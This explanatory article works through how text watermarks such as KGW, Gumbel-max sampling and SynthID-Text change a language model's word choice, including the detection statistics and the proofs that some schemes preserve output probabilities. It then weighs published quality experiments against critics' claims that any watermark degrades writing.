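# Does watermarking a language model's text change what it says?

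## How a watermark enters the choice of words

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the wording of machine-written text that readers can't notice but anyone with the secret key can test for. Developers add it by changing how software picks each word from a language model's candidates, and computer scientists have disagreed for several years about whether this also makes the writing worse, less varied or less accurate. The disagreement became public in August 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced that it would watermark text from its new models worldwide (Axios, *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, 2026). It did so because the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make machine-written text detectable. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told its users of similar plans the same month, according to Information Age. In *How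 Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic denied that the watermark has any practical effect on the quality or content of Claude's answers. The technology blogger John Gruber had already written in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts 'How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content' Without Explaining How Claude Marks* (2026) that the plan "ought to be poison to the Claude brand". Who is right depends largely on the arithmetic used to choose each word.

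### Sampling, temperature and entropy

A language model writes one token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, at a time. A typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

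Suppose a model is continuing Anthropic's example sentence, "The weather today was cold and…", and only three next words are possible. The model gives "overcast" a logit of 2.00, "grey" 1.49 and "damp" 1.08. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 4.44 and 2.94. Dividing each by their sum, 14.77, gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Nothing is random up to this point, so the same text always yields the same three probabilities.

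A small piece of software outside the neural network then picks the word. In chatbots, it usually draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so over many runs "overcast" ends half of the sentences, "grey" three in ten and "damp" two in ten. This is why one prompt can produce several different answers. If the software always took the most likely word instead, a policy known as greedy decoding, the sentence would end in "overcast" every time. Once a word is picked, it is added to the text, the model computes new logits, and the process repeats.

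Developers can adjust how random the draw is, usually through the temperature, a number by which the software divides every logit before it applies the softmax. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5 the gaps between the logits double, and the probabilities of the three words become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "overcast" approaches 1 and the draw turns into greedy decoding. Many systems also discard unlikely candidates before the draw. For example, top-k sampling with k = 100 keeps only the 100 most likely tokens.

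Entropy measures how much choice remains after these adjustments. It is close to zero when one token is almost certain and grows as the probabilities spread out. By Claude Shannon's standard measure, the three words have 1.49 bits of entropy at a temperature of 1 and 1.23 bits at a temperature of 0.5. Three equally likely words would have 1.58 bits. A position where one word has a probability of 0.99 and one other word has 0.01 has only 0.08 bits. Anthropic's example of such a position is the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where only "Mathematica" fits.

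Every watermark described below acts when the software draws the next word, after the network has computed its probabilities. None requires retraining or adds hidden characters. All of them use up entropy, because a pattern can form only where the software could have picked more than one word. Where one word has a probability of exactly 1, there is no entropy, and none of these designs leaves a mark.

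### KGW: a bonus for green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that other researchers most often use as a benchmark. Later papers call it KGW, after the initials of the paper's first three authors.

Before each draw, the software feeds the secret key and the preceding token, or the last few tokens, into a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. That number starts a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share of the vocabulary, written γ, which most of the experiments set to a half or a quarter. Because the split depends on the preceding text, the same word may be green in one sentence and red in the next.

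The simplest way to watermark text is to forbid the model from using the red words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe this "hard" version as a proof of concept before discarding it. It works badly when only one word is likely to come next. After "Barack", the next word is nearly always "Obama", and if "Obama" is red at that position, the model cannot write the name.

In their softer working version, the software adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token, leaves the red logits alone, and then applies the softmax as usual. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives an equivalent method that is easier to follow by hand, which is to multiply the probability of each green token by e to the power δ and then rescale so that everything adds up to 1. Suppose that "grey" is the only green word of the three and that δ is 2, a common setting, which makes the multiplier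 7.39. "Grey" goes from 0.3 to 2.22, "overcast" stays at 0.5 and "damp" at 0.2, and the total is 2.92. After rescaling, the software draws the next word with a probability of 0.76 for "grey", 0.17 for "overcast" and 0.07 for "damp".

A reader would hardly object to "grey". In the next sentence the lists change and another word gets the bonus. Over a few hundred tokens, however, the text accumulates many more green words than expected by chance, and that surplus is the watermark. The constant δ sets the watermark's strength. A larger bonus produces a larger surplus and influences the choice of words more strongly.

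Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that the soft rule has almost no effect where one word is clearly right, because that word's logit is so far ahead that a bonus of 2 for its rivals cannot close the gap. This is usually what happens, but the bonus still multiplies the odds of a green word against a red one by 7.39 at every position. If the right word is red and has a probability of 0.99, and a wrong but green word has the remaining 0.01, the wrong word's probability rises to 0.07. If the wrong word starts at one in ten thousand, it rises to about seven in ten thousand. Such changes are too small to see in any single sentence. Whether they matter depends on how many such positions a text contains and how one wrong token affects the rest of it.

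The designer must also choose how many preceding tokens go into the hash. With a single token, an attacker who collects enough marked text can count which words tend to follow which and so reconstruct part of the lists without the key. A longer window makes this much harder, but it also makes the mark more fragile, because editing one word scrambles the lists at every position whose window includes it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend two or three tokens for the basic scheme.

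### Gumbel-max: keyed numbers in place of the draw

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working at OpenAI, took a different approach in 2022. He left the probabilities unchanged and replaced the random draw with a pseudorandom one, as he explains in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. A formula generates pseudorandom numbers from a secret key, and nobody without the key can tell them from random ones.

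Starting the software's ordinary random generator from the secret key would mark the text, but the mark would be very hard to find again. To check a passage, the examiner would have to rerun the model on the original prompt and see whether the same words came out. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues point out in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* that the examiner does not know the prompt and cannot try every possible one.

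Aaronson's scheme gets round this by giving each candidate word a number, r, between 0 and 1, which the software computes from the key, the last few tokens and the candidate itself. To take the model's probabilities into account, the software raises each r to the power 1/p, where p is the word's probability, and picks the word with the largest result. Suppose "overcast" gets 0.6, "grey" 0.7 and "damp" 0.4. The weighted values are 0.6² = 0.36 for "overcast", 0.7 to the power 3.33 = 0.30 for "grey", and 0.4⁵ = 0.01 for "damp". "Overcast" wins, although "grey" had the higher r, because the model gave "overcast" a higher probability. After a different run of words, "grey" might receive 0.9. Its weighted value would then be 0.70, and "overcast" would need an r above 0.84 to beat it.

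The exponent 1/p ensures that, over many different keys, the rule chooses each word exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify. The name comes from an equivalent form, familiar in statistics, which adds random noise called Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each word's probability and picks the word with the highest result.

Given the same key, preceding tokens and model probabilities, this procedure always picks the same word. The scheme does nothing at a temperature of zero, since there is no random draw to replace. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal. OpenAI did not release the prototype.

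### SynthID-Text: a tournament between candidates

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, combined elements of both earlier schemes with a new way of picking each word. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the result, SynthID-Text. Google uses SynthID-Text on the output of its Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic describes Claude's watermark as a version of it.

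The software first hashes the secret key together with the last four tokens. From this hash it derives a series of scoring functions, one for each round of a knockout tournament. Each function assigns every word in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The software then draws a set of candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times and an implausible one rarely appears. It pairs the candidates, advances the word in each pair with the higher score for that round, and breaks ties at random. It then pairs the winners and scores them with the next function, repeating this until one word remains, which it adds to the text.

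A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates. A typical draw from the example would be four copies of "overcast", two of "grey" and two of "damp". Let the keyed scores over the three rounds be 0, 1, 1 for "overcast", 1, 1, 0 for "grey" and 1, 0, 1 for "damp". The first round might go as follows:

- "grey" beats "overcast", 1 to 0;
- "overcast" meets another "overcast" and goes through whatever its score;
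- "damp" beats "overcast", 1 to 0;
- "grey" and "damp" tie at 1, and chance sends "grey" through.

In the second round, "grey" beats "damp", while "overcast" ties with the other "grey" and wins at random. In the final, "overcast" has a 1 and "grey" a 0, so the sentence ends in "overcast". Two of its three scores are 1s, slightly more than a word picked without the key would have on average. Every marked token adds a small surplus of 1s in this way.

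When both candidates in a match are the same word, as with the two copies of "overcast", the scores can't affect the result. Where the model is nearly certain of the next word, almost every match is like this, so the expected word carries no watermark. *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking* (Willett, 2026) gives the example of "All the world's a…", where "stage" has a 99% chance of coming next and both candidates are "stage" in 98% of the matches.

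Google's standard version has 30 rounds, which would require drawing 2³⁰ candidates, about a billion, for every token. The software can instead calculate how each round changes the probabilities. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that multiplies each word's probability by (1 + the word's score − the total probability of all words that score 1). If "grey" alone scores 1, its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.3 × (1 + 1 − 0.3) = 0.51, while "overcast" falls to 0.35 and "damp" to 0.14. The next round starts from those probabilities with new scores. On one of Google's smaller open models, all 30 rounds added 0.57% to the time per token.

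More tournament rounds make the watermark easier to detect. Willett cites tests on 100-token passages in which the detector recognised 4% of marked texts with one round and 88% with 28. The gain tapers off because each round uses up some of the entropy, leaving less for later rounds.

A last safeguard, which Dathathri and colleagues call repeated context masking, is meant to limit repetition. If the same four tokens appear twice in an answer, the hash and the scores are the same both times, and the text may tend to repeat the same continuation. Google's software therefore keeps a list of the four-token windows it has already used. When one recurs within the same answer, the software skips the tournament and draws the next token in the ordinary way.

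### Testing a text for the mark

Anyone with the key can test a text without the model or the prompt. The text itself contains the preceding tokens, so the software can recompute the hash at each position and look up the score of the word that appears there.

For KGW this means counting green words. A person who writes without the key will hit the green list by accident at a rate of about γ. With G green tokens in a text of T tokens, the detector computes

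z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which is the surplus of green tokens over the expected number, measured in standard deviations. Kirchenbauer and colleagues show a marked passage of 36 tokens with γ at a quarter. Chance would supply 9 green tokens and the passage has 28, a surplus of more than seven standard deviations. The probability of so many green tokens in an unmarked text is about 6 in 100 trillion.

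The examiner has to decide how high z must be before a text counts as marked, and may flag an unmarked text (a false positive) or fail to flag a marked one (a miss). With a threshold of z = 4, the theoretical rate of false positives is 3 in 100,000. A text of 200 tokens with γ at a half would need roughly 128 green tokens to reach that threshold, where chance would give 100. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 such texts at each of several strengths with OPT-1.3B, a small open model. The detector caught 76.7% of them with δ at 1, 98.4% with δ at 2, and 99.6% with δ at 5.

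Those experiments flagged at most one unmarked text in any run. But five hundred texts are far too few to confirm a rate of 3 in 100,000, so that figure rests on a theory that treats every token as a separate coin toss. Repeated phrases violate this assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that repeats the full name forty times gets forty green tokens from a single toss, and the detector could wrongly flag a human author's text. The paper's remedy is to count each repeated sequence only once.

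Most of the watermarked texts that the detector missed had low entropy. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues set aside the quarter of the texts with the lowest entropy, the detector caught all of the rest. In one of the missed texts, the model had reproduced a newspaper's sports report almost word for word, and the passage had slightly fewer green tokens than would be expected by chance.

The other two designs use the same logic but count something different. For SynthID-Text, the simplest detector averages the 0s and 1s of all the words over all the rounds. An unmarked text averages about 0.5. With a single round, the expected average for a marked text depends on how often the two words drawn are the same. The winner has a score of 1 in three cases out of four if the words are different, and in one case out of two if they are the same. In the weather example, the two draws coincide 38% of the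 time, so the expected average is 0.655. At the position where "stage" has a probability of 0.99, it is 0.505, which is nearly indistinguishable from the average for unmarked text.

The detector for Gumbel-max adds up −ln(1 − r) over the words of the text. Each word's value is large when r is close to 1, and averages 1.0 for words picked without the key. In a marked text, most of the evidence comes from the surprising words. A word the model gave a probability of 0.5 averages 1.5, a word with a probability of 0.2 averages about 2.3, and a word that was certain averages 1.0, the same as without the key.

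Researchers usually compare schemes with such different scores by their detection rate at 1% false positives (written TPR@1%FPR in papers). Dathathri and colleagues compute it by scoring a large collection of human-written answers with the detector, setting the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it, and counting the share of marked texts that exceed it. This makes the comparison fair, but a 1% false positive rate is lenient. A university that tested 10,000 honest essays at this threshold would wrongly accuse about 100 students. At KGW's threshold of z = 4, the expected number is 0.3. A scheme with a high detection rate at 1% false positives may therefore need a stronger mark or longer texts before anyone can rely on it for accusations.

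Detection rates also vary widely between models at the same setting. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested their own watermark, a relative of Aaronson's, on the language model LLaMA-7B and could reliably detect it from 35 tokens, even after corrupting 40 to 50% of them at random. On Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, they could detect the watermark in only about a quarter of the answers, whose median length was around 100 tokens. Instruction training makes a model's next word more predictable, which leaves less randomness for the watermark to use. The Alpaca figure is more relevant to today's chatbots because they have all had such training.

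### Distortionary and distribution-preserving settings

With a given key and a given run of preceding words, every design described here changes the odds of the next word. KGW moved the probability of "grey" from 0.3 to 0.76, one round of the tournament moved it to 0.51, and Gumbel-max always moves it to either 0 or 1. The designs differ in whether these changes cancel out when averaged over all possible secret keys. They do in a distribution-preserving watermark, which leaves each token's average probability unchanged, but not in a distortionary one. Distribution-preserving watermarks are also commonly called "distortion-free", "non-distortionary" or "unbiased".

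KGW is distortionary, as the three-word example shows. If each word is equally likely to be green or red, there are eight possible colourings. Averaging the new probabilities over all eight at δ = 2 gives "overcast" 0.46 instead of 0.5, and "damp" 0.23 instead of 0.2. The bonus raises unlikely words' probabilities in some colourings more than it lowers them in others, so on average it flattens the distribution. Aaronson's original form of Gumbel-max is distribution-preserving, but a strengthened variant, which Rieff and colleagues also test, loses this property by giving the keyed numbers more weight than the probabilities warrant.

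Whether SynthID-Text preserves the model's probabilities on average depends on how many candidates take part in each match. Dathathri and colleagues prove that with exactly two, as in the tournament above, the average over keys equals the model's own probabilities. With three or more, a word with a score of 1 has more opponents to eliminate, which strengthens the watermark, but the average no longer matches those probabilities. The table applies each rule once to the weather example.

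| Rule | "Grey", when it alone is green or scores 1 | "Overcast", averaged over all eight colourings |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| KGW, δ = 2 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| SynthID-Text, one round, two candidates per match | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| SynthID-Text, one round, three candidates per match | 0.66 | 0.485 |

The shift in the last row looks negligible. It is the effect of one round, however, and the standard tournament has thirty.

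A developer might accept that shift to make the watermark easier to detect. Rieff and colleagues watermarked the answers of several open models to 2,000 medical examination questions. On Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, the detection rate at 1% false positives was 48.4% with two candidates per match, the distribution-preserving setting. It rose to 84.5% with three candidates, 97.2% with four and 99.1% with five. With two candidates, the rate was 91.1% on Gemma-3-12B and 38.3% on the larger Llama-3.1-70B. So a provider that wants to detect nearly every answer from a very confident model may find two candidates too few for texts of ordinary length.

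The name "SynthID-Text" therefore does not identify which watermark an experiment tested, and a result obtained with five candidates per match does not carry over to a system that uses two. Google runs Gemini on the distribution-preserving setting. Anthropic states that its watermark changes only the source of the randomness. That description fits the distribution-preserving setting and not the others, but Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* notes that the company has not published Claude's exact settings.

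## The case that a watermark costs nothing

A chatbot's software draws words at random whether or not anyone watermarks the text. Those who think a watermark does no harm say it replaces one source of random numbers with another and leaves the odds of every word unchanged. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Aaronson said that the quality of the output "isn't degraded at all", because his scheme changes only how the software uses the model's probabilities. He recalled that people found this the most counterintuitive part of the idea. OpenAI shelved the scheme partly because it feared that customers would hate the thought of a watermark and leave for a competitor.

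### Swapping one source of chance for another

Anthropic makes the argument with a game of Monopoly. Instead of rolling a die, the players open a book of the digits of pi at a random place and use each digit as the next roll, skipping 0, 7, 8 and 9. The moves are as unpredictable as before, and nobody gains or loses by the change. But someone who knows pi and later sees the full list of moves can work out that the players probably used it.

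In *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke imagines friends who want to bet on coin flips but have no coin. They take the number of seconds since midnight, count that many words into the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and bet on whether that word has an odd or even number of letters. Goedecke concedes in a footnote that this might slightly favour even numbers. Both comparisons are weak on this point, because a substitute for the coin is harmless only if it gives the same odds, which the designer of a watermark has to prove.

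Goedecke uses the comparison to answer writers who objected to Anthropic's example sentence, saying that the choice between "overcast" and "grey" matters a great deal in good prose. He replies that they imagine an unmarked Claude choosing "overcast" and a marked one choosing "grey", but if Claude prefers "overcast" by 80% to 20%, readers get "grey" 20% of the time from both. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, traces the complaint to a belief that a model has one true answer, so that any other answer must be worse. In fact, a model can give a different answer each time a user regenerates its reply.

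Anthropic adds that the watermark won't push Claude towards a word it would not otherwise have considered, such as "nubilous", an obscure synonym for "overcast". The method of Dathathri and colleagues supports this, because it runs its tournament only after the software has discarded the unlikely candidates, so a discarded word cannot be chosen. A rare word that remains is as likely to be chosen as it would be without the watermark, on average over keys.

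The company also says the watermark uses "low-stakes choices". This is loose, because the software uses only probabilities and doesn't measure what is at stake. The argument holds without such a measure, because if a model gives a wrong date a 5% chance, a watermark that preserves the odds leaves that chance at 5%.

Google is a little more cautious than Anthropic when it addresses developers. Its documentation for SynthID-Text promises a watermark "without significantly affecting text quality".

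### Why Gumbel-max keeps the odds

Gumbel-max picks the word with the largest value of r to the power 1/p, where r is the word's keyed number and p is its probability. When the r's are random, it picks each word with probability exactly p. The proof uses the fact from calculus that if r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of r to the power k is 1/(k + 1).

In the weather sentence, the three words have probabilities of 0.5 for "overcast", 0.3 for "grey" and 0.2 for "damp". If "overcast" gets an r of 0.6, its weighted value is 0.6² = 0.36. "Grey" has a lower weighted value if its r is below 0.36^0.3 = 0.736, and "damp" does if its r is below 0.36^0.2 = 0.815. The r values are independent, so the probability that both words have lower weighted values than "overcast" is 0.736 × 0.815 = 0.60.

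This equals the r that "overcast" started with, and the same holds for any other r. The rivals' probabilities add up to 0.5, so the two thresholds multiply to the square root of r², which is r. "Overcast" therefore wins with probability r, which averages 0.5.

For "grey", the rivals' probabilities add up to 0.7. Its chance of winning is r to the power 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the average of that is 1/3.33 = 0.3. For "damp" the chance is r⁴, with an average of 1/5 = 0.2. The general rule for a word with probability p is

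P(word wins) = average of r^((1 − p)/p) = 1 / ((1 − p)/p + 1) = p.

It holds for a vocabulary of any size, because the rivals' probabilities always add up to 1 − p.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a watermark that researchers at Meta built on Gumbel-max, gives a proof that is easier to picture. It converts each r into a random waiting time that averages 1/p, and the watermark picks the word with the shortest wait. This is like three bells that ring at random moments. In ten minutes, the "overcast" bell rings five times on average, the "grey" bell three times and the "damp" bell twice, so the next bell to ring is "overcast" half the time.

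### Why a two-candidate tournament keeps them too

The proof for SynthID-Text relies on symmetry. If the two candidates in a match are different words, each is equally likely to have the higher keyed score, and ties are broken at random. Averaged over keys, the match picks between two ordinary draws from the model with equal probability, so the winner is also an ordinary draw.

The arithmetic for "grey" confirms it. Both candidates are "grey" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of matches, and "grey" always wins those. Exactly one candidate is "grey" in 42% of matches, and "grey" wins half of those. "Grey" therefore wins 9% + 21% = 30% of all matches.

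Rieff and colleagues' formula for a single round leads to the same result. Swapping the 0s and 1s in any assignment of scores gives another assignment, and random keys produce both equally often.

| Scores in the round | "Overcast" | "Grey" | "Damp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "grey" scores 1 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Only "grey" scores 0 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Average of the two | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

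The next round starts from one of these altered sets of probabilities, say 0.35, 0.51 and 0.14, and uses new scores, which have their own mirror images. Averaging over these scores gives back the set the round started from. Averaging over the first round's scores as well gives back the model's own probabilities, and the same reasoning extends to all thirty rounds.

With three candidates per match, the effects of the two opposite scorings no longer cancel out. When "grey" alone scores 1, it wins if at least one of the three draws is "grey", which has a probability of 0.657. When it alone scores 0, it wins only if all three draws are "grey", which has a probability of 0.027. The average of these two probabilities is 0.34 instead of 0.30.

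### From one word to a whole answer

Both proofs concern a single word and an average over all keys. Dathathri and colleagues call this property single-token non-distortion, and they distinguish it from a stronger one that covers a complete response. For a prompt x and any possible response y, the stronger property requires that

average over keys of P(y | x, key) = P(y | x) without a watermark.

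Preserving the probabilities of each word does not guarantee preserving those of the whole answer. Suppose the same four words occur twice in an answer, and the model gives the three weather words the same probabilities both times, with 50% for "overcast". Ordinary sampling would produce "overcast" in both places 25% of the time. With Gumbel-max, the keyed numbers are identical in both places, so the software picks the same word twice, and the chance of a double "overcast" is 50%. Each place still has "overcast" half the time across keys, as the proof shows, but the answer repeats itself more often than it would under ordinary sampling.

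Sander and colleagues had an open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, write solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, then discarded those that were unfinished, repetitive or wrong. They kept 48.0% of the unmarked solutions, 48.2% of those marked with SynthID-Text and only 39.8% of those marked with plain Gumbel-max. Plain Gumbel-max therefore reduced the number of usable solutions by about a sixth, even though the proof that it preserves each token's distribution is sound. The researchers attribute the loss to repetition loops. TextSeal reduces this problem by choosing at random between two secret keys for each word, and they kept 47.0% of its solutions.

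Repeated context masking switches the watermark off when a four-token window recurs. With it, Dathathri and colleagues prove the stronger property for one response at a time. The proof extends to several responses if the software also remembers windows from earlier ones, but this makes the watermark somewhat harder to detect and takes more computing. They chose to remember windows only within each response, and acknowledge that this reduces the variety between responses.

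Neither theorem describes what a particular key does. A provider has to reuse its key to test for the watermark later. Under a given key, Gumbel-max might always pick "damp" after a certain run of words, for every user whose answer reaches that point with the same probabilities. The case for harmlessness relies here on the hash, which yields new numbers for each new run of words, so a long and varied text under one key behaves much like a text written under many. This works only if users can't distinguish the numbers from truly random ones, a condition that Aaronson stated in his 2022 lecture.

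In practice, the choice of key can matter a little. Sander and colleagues tested the open model Qwen 3.5-27B on the multiple-choice exam MMLU with five different keys. Without masking, its accuracy averaged 87.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. With masking, it averaged 87.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, close to the 87.6% and 0.5 points from five unmarked runs.

### What users and paid readers noticed

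The largest test took place on Google's chatbot, Gemini. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01 percentage points higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Google then turned the watermark on for everyone.

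Random assignment and real users make this good evidence against any large fault, but it is less precise than the figure of 20 million suggests. The researchers calculated both rates as shares of the feedback received, which excludes responses that users didn't rate, and they don't report how many were rated. If users rated one response in a hundred, and thumbs up and down were equally common, each model would have about 100,000 ratings. The 95% margin of error on the difference would then be about 0.44 percentage points, more than twenty times the differences observed. The experiment also tested only the distribution-preserving setting, so it can't show whether stronger settings affect quality.

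Dathathri and colleagues also ran a smaller, controlled test. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers by Gemma 7B-IT, a small open model, to 3,000 questions from the ELI5 ("explain like I'm five") collection, judging grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. The researchers found no significant preference on any of the five, whether they counted ties or left them out. They published the answers and ratings.

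Anthropic cites both experiments in support of its own watermark and adds that in internal testing it has "seen no impact" on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. The announcement leaves out the data, how many answers the company compared, who or what judged them, and how small an effect the tests could have detected. Outsiders can therefore assess Claude's watermark only from the proofs, which apply if Claude uses two candidates per match, and from experiments on other companies' models.

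Meta's test of TextSeal is the most informative of the human comparisons. Sander and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answer 6,000 questions in five languages, once with the watermark and once without. Three annotators, all with postgraduate education and native-level command of the language, judged each pair without knowing which answer was watermarked. They could prefer either answer or call the two equally good or equally bad, and the majority decided.

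| Language | Pairs | Marked answer preferred | Unmarked answer preferred | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,000 | 124 | 146 | 1,730 |
| Arabic | 1,000 | 201 | 181 | 618 |
| Chinese | 1,000 | 84 | 74 | 842 |
| Hindi | 1,000 | 91 | 89 | 820 |
| Japanese | 1,000 | 143 | 130 | 727 |
| All | 6,000 | 643 | 620 | 4,737 |

The marked answers won 50.9% of the decided pairs, well within what chance would produce. A test too weak to detect a difference could give the same result, so Sander and colleagues also tested for equivalence, checking whether the data ruled out a difference larger than 5 percentage points of all pairs. The overall difference was 0.4 points in the watermark's favour, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.6 to +1.4. Four of the languages also passed when tested separately. Arabic narrowly failed, but only because the data could not exclude a preference of up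 to 5.2 points for the marked answers.

Some details weaken the result slightly. The last column includes 706 pairs on which the three annotators gave three different verdicts, which shows disagreement rather than indifference. In Japanese, all three agreed on only 17% of pairs. The prompt also asked for just 50 to 150 words of plain prose, and a reader might notice more in a long essay. But the researchers used one fixed key throughout, as a provider would, so the result applies to the situation that the proofs leave open.

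One measurement from the same experiment fits the theory less well. GPT-OSS-20B reasons at length before it answers, and the watermark was applied to that reasoning too. The marked reasoning averaged 240 tokens and the unmarked 207, a 16% increase, and the marked reasoning was longer in all five languages. Sander and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling variance, which is hard to accept for 6,000 pairs. They capped the reasoning at 2,000 tokens, and even if the lengths varied as widely as the cap allows, the standard error of the difference would be about 12 tokens, while the gap was 33. Repetition is a possible cause, since their main experiments did not mask recurring windows. The final answers were nearly equal in length, at 150 and 147 tokens, so the annotators would not have seen the difference. Anthropic says that its watermark produces no extra tokens.

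Goedecke's *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* describes an online quiz that readers can take themselves. He generated thirty answers for it with the open model Qwen3-30B. Each question has three answers, one of them watermarked with SynthID-Text, so a guesser would be right a third of the time. As the title indicates, readers could not pick out the watermarked answers. But the quiz measured whether people can spot a watermark, and a text could be slightly worse without anyone being able to tell why.

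### Could ratings register a slightly worse word?

The obvious objection to the Gemini experiment is that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a coarse measure of quality. People press thumbs-down when an answer is wrong or useless, and hardly anyone would do so because it said "damp" where "overcast" would have read better. A watermark could make thousands of such choices a little worse without changing the ratings. Side-by-side comparisons are more sensitive, but when four pairs in five end without a preference, they could also miss small losses.

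The argument does not depend on the ratings. Suppose a reader gives the weather sentence 10 points if it ends in "overcast", 9 for "grey" and 4 for "damp". Without a watermark, the expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.5. Gumbel-max and the two-candidate tournament give each word the same probability as before, on average over keys, so the expected score is still 8.5. The expected scores would also match for any other reader's points, however fine the distinctions. The stronger theorem covers whole answers. If every possible response keeps its probability on average over keys, every measure of a single response's quality keeps its expected value.

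The ratings are therefore a more modest check for programming errors, badly chosen keys and loops. A theorem about ideal random numbers may not cover these problems, which would often spoil an answer badly enough for users to object. A single key can still give an unlucky result at a particular point in a particular answer, where it may pick "damp" every time. It will give lucky results at other points, and over varied text the two should roughly balance.

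The reply depends on the proof behind it, and no such proof covers a scheme like KGW. With a δ of 2, KGW makes "damp" more likely on average, and the demanding reader's expected score drops from 8.5 to 8.3. Thumbs-up ratings could easily fail to show that difference.

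## The case that every watermark costs something

John Gruber set out the critics' case in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, published on Daring Fireball the day after Anthropic explained its method. He starts by claiming that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" describe the same event in different tones, and a careful writer has a reason for picking one. Gruber wants a chatbot to take the same care. He accepts slightly worse wording in return for faster or cheaper answers. But a watermark, he argues, gives him nothing in return, and it affects even conversations that nobody else will read.

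Gruber also rejects the Gemini experiment as evidence. He says he wouldn't press thumbs-down because an answer named bananas where pineapple would have fitted better. When Google calls the difference in quality "negligible", he takes this to mean that the text is slightly worse and that users are too careless to notice. He adds that Gemini may have had little quality to lose, just as diners won't notice a switch to instant coffee if the restaurant's regular coffee is bad. However, the ratings don't support "slightly worse", since the difference was tiny, statistically insignificant and in favour of the watermarked answers.

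The technology news site 404 Media made a similar argument in *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All*. The article compares two of the answers that Google published, one with the phrase "respiratory failure" and the other with "cessation of breathing", and objects that nobody can give a reason for the difference. It also quotes the journalism academic Jeff Jarvis, who wrote that Anthropic "declares words fungible, language random, choice meaningless". But two unmarked answers would differ in the same way and for no better reason. The writer concedes this, having realised while writing that the real objection was to all AI-generated text.

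Both critics complain that Anthropic treats code as exact and prose as loose. The company's wording gives that impression, but the software has no separate rule for code. A closing bracket carries hardly any mark because the model gives it a very high probability, and a word in a poem with the same probability would carry just as little.

### Must a watermark make text worse?

Gruber argues that a watermark makes text worse "by definition". He reasons that the method must sometimes raise the chance of a worse word and lower the chance of the model's best one, which makes the text worse unless the model's scores are wrong. He is thinking of green and red lists, which he compares to a crooked coin that lands on one side 51% of the time. He recommends an online explainer by James Padolsey. A commenter on Aaronson's *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* pointed out that the explainer demonstrates a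 variant of KGW and mentions other designs only in passing.

The argument works against green lists. KGW makes unlikely words more likely on average, and in the weather sentence a δ of 2 has nearly the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to about 1.3. A developer who had found that the model wrote best at a temperature of 1 would lose some of that quality.

This argument fails against a distribution-preserving watermark because it counts only the keys that lower a word's chance of being chosen. The two-candidate tournament raises the chance of "overcast" under some keys as much as it lowers it under others. An unmarked model doesn't always choose its top word either. Aaronson replied to Gruber's supporters that the original document was only ever "a cloud of probabilities".

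Some of Gruber's other opponents overstate this reply. In Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing*, the software developer Daniel Jalkut denies that there is "one true token" and concludes that pushing the model from one acceptable word to another is as likely to improve the text as to harm it. That is true only if the pushes balance out, and under KGW they don't, because the words that gain probability on average are the ones the model rated lower. In *LLMs aren’t writing*, Moren makes the safer argument that if a correct word existed, the model should choose it every time, which it doesn't.

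In Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), Gruber grants that models draw words at random and that always taking the most likely word makes prose worse. This undercuts his first argument, because it means the model's probabilities don't rank words by quality, so lowering the most likely word's probability doesn't by itself make the prose worse.

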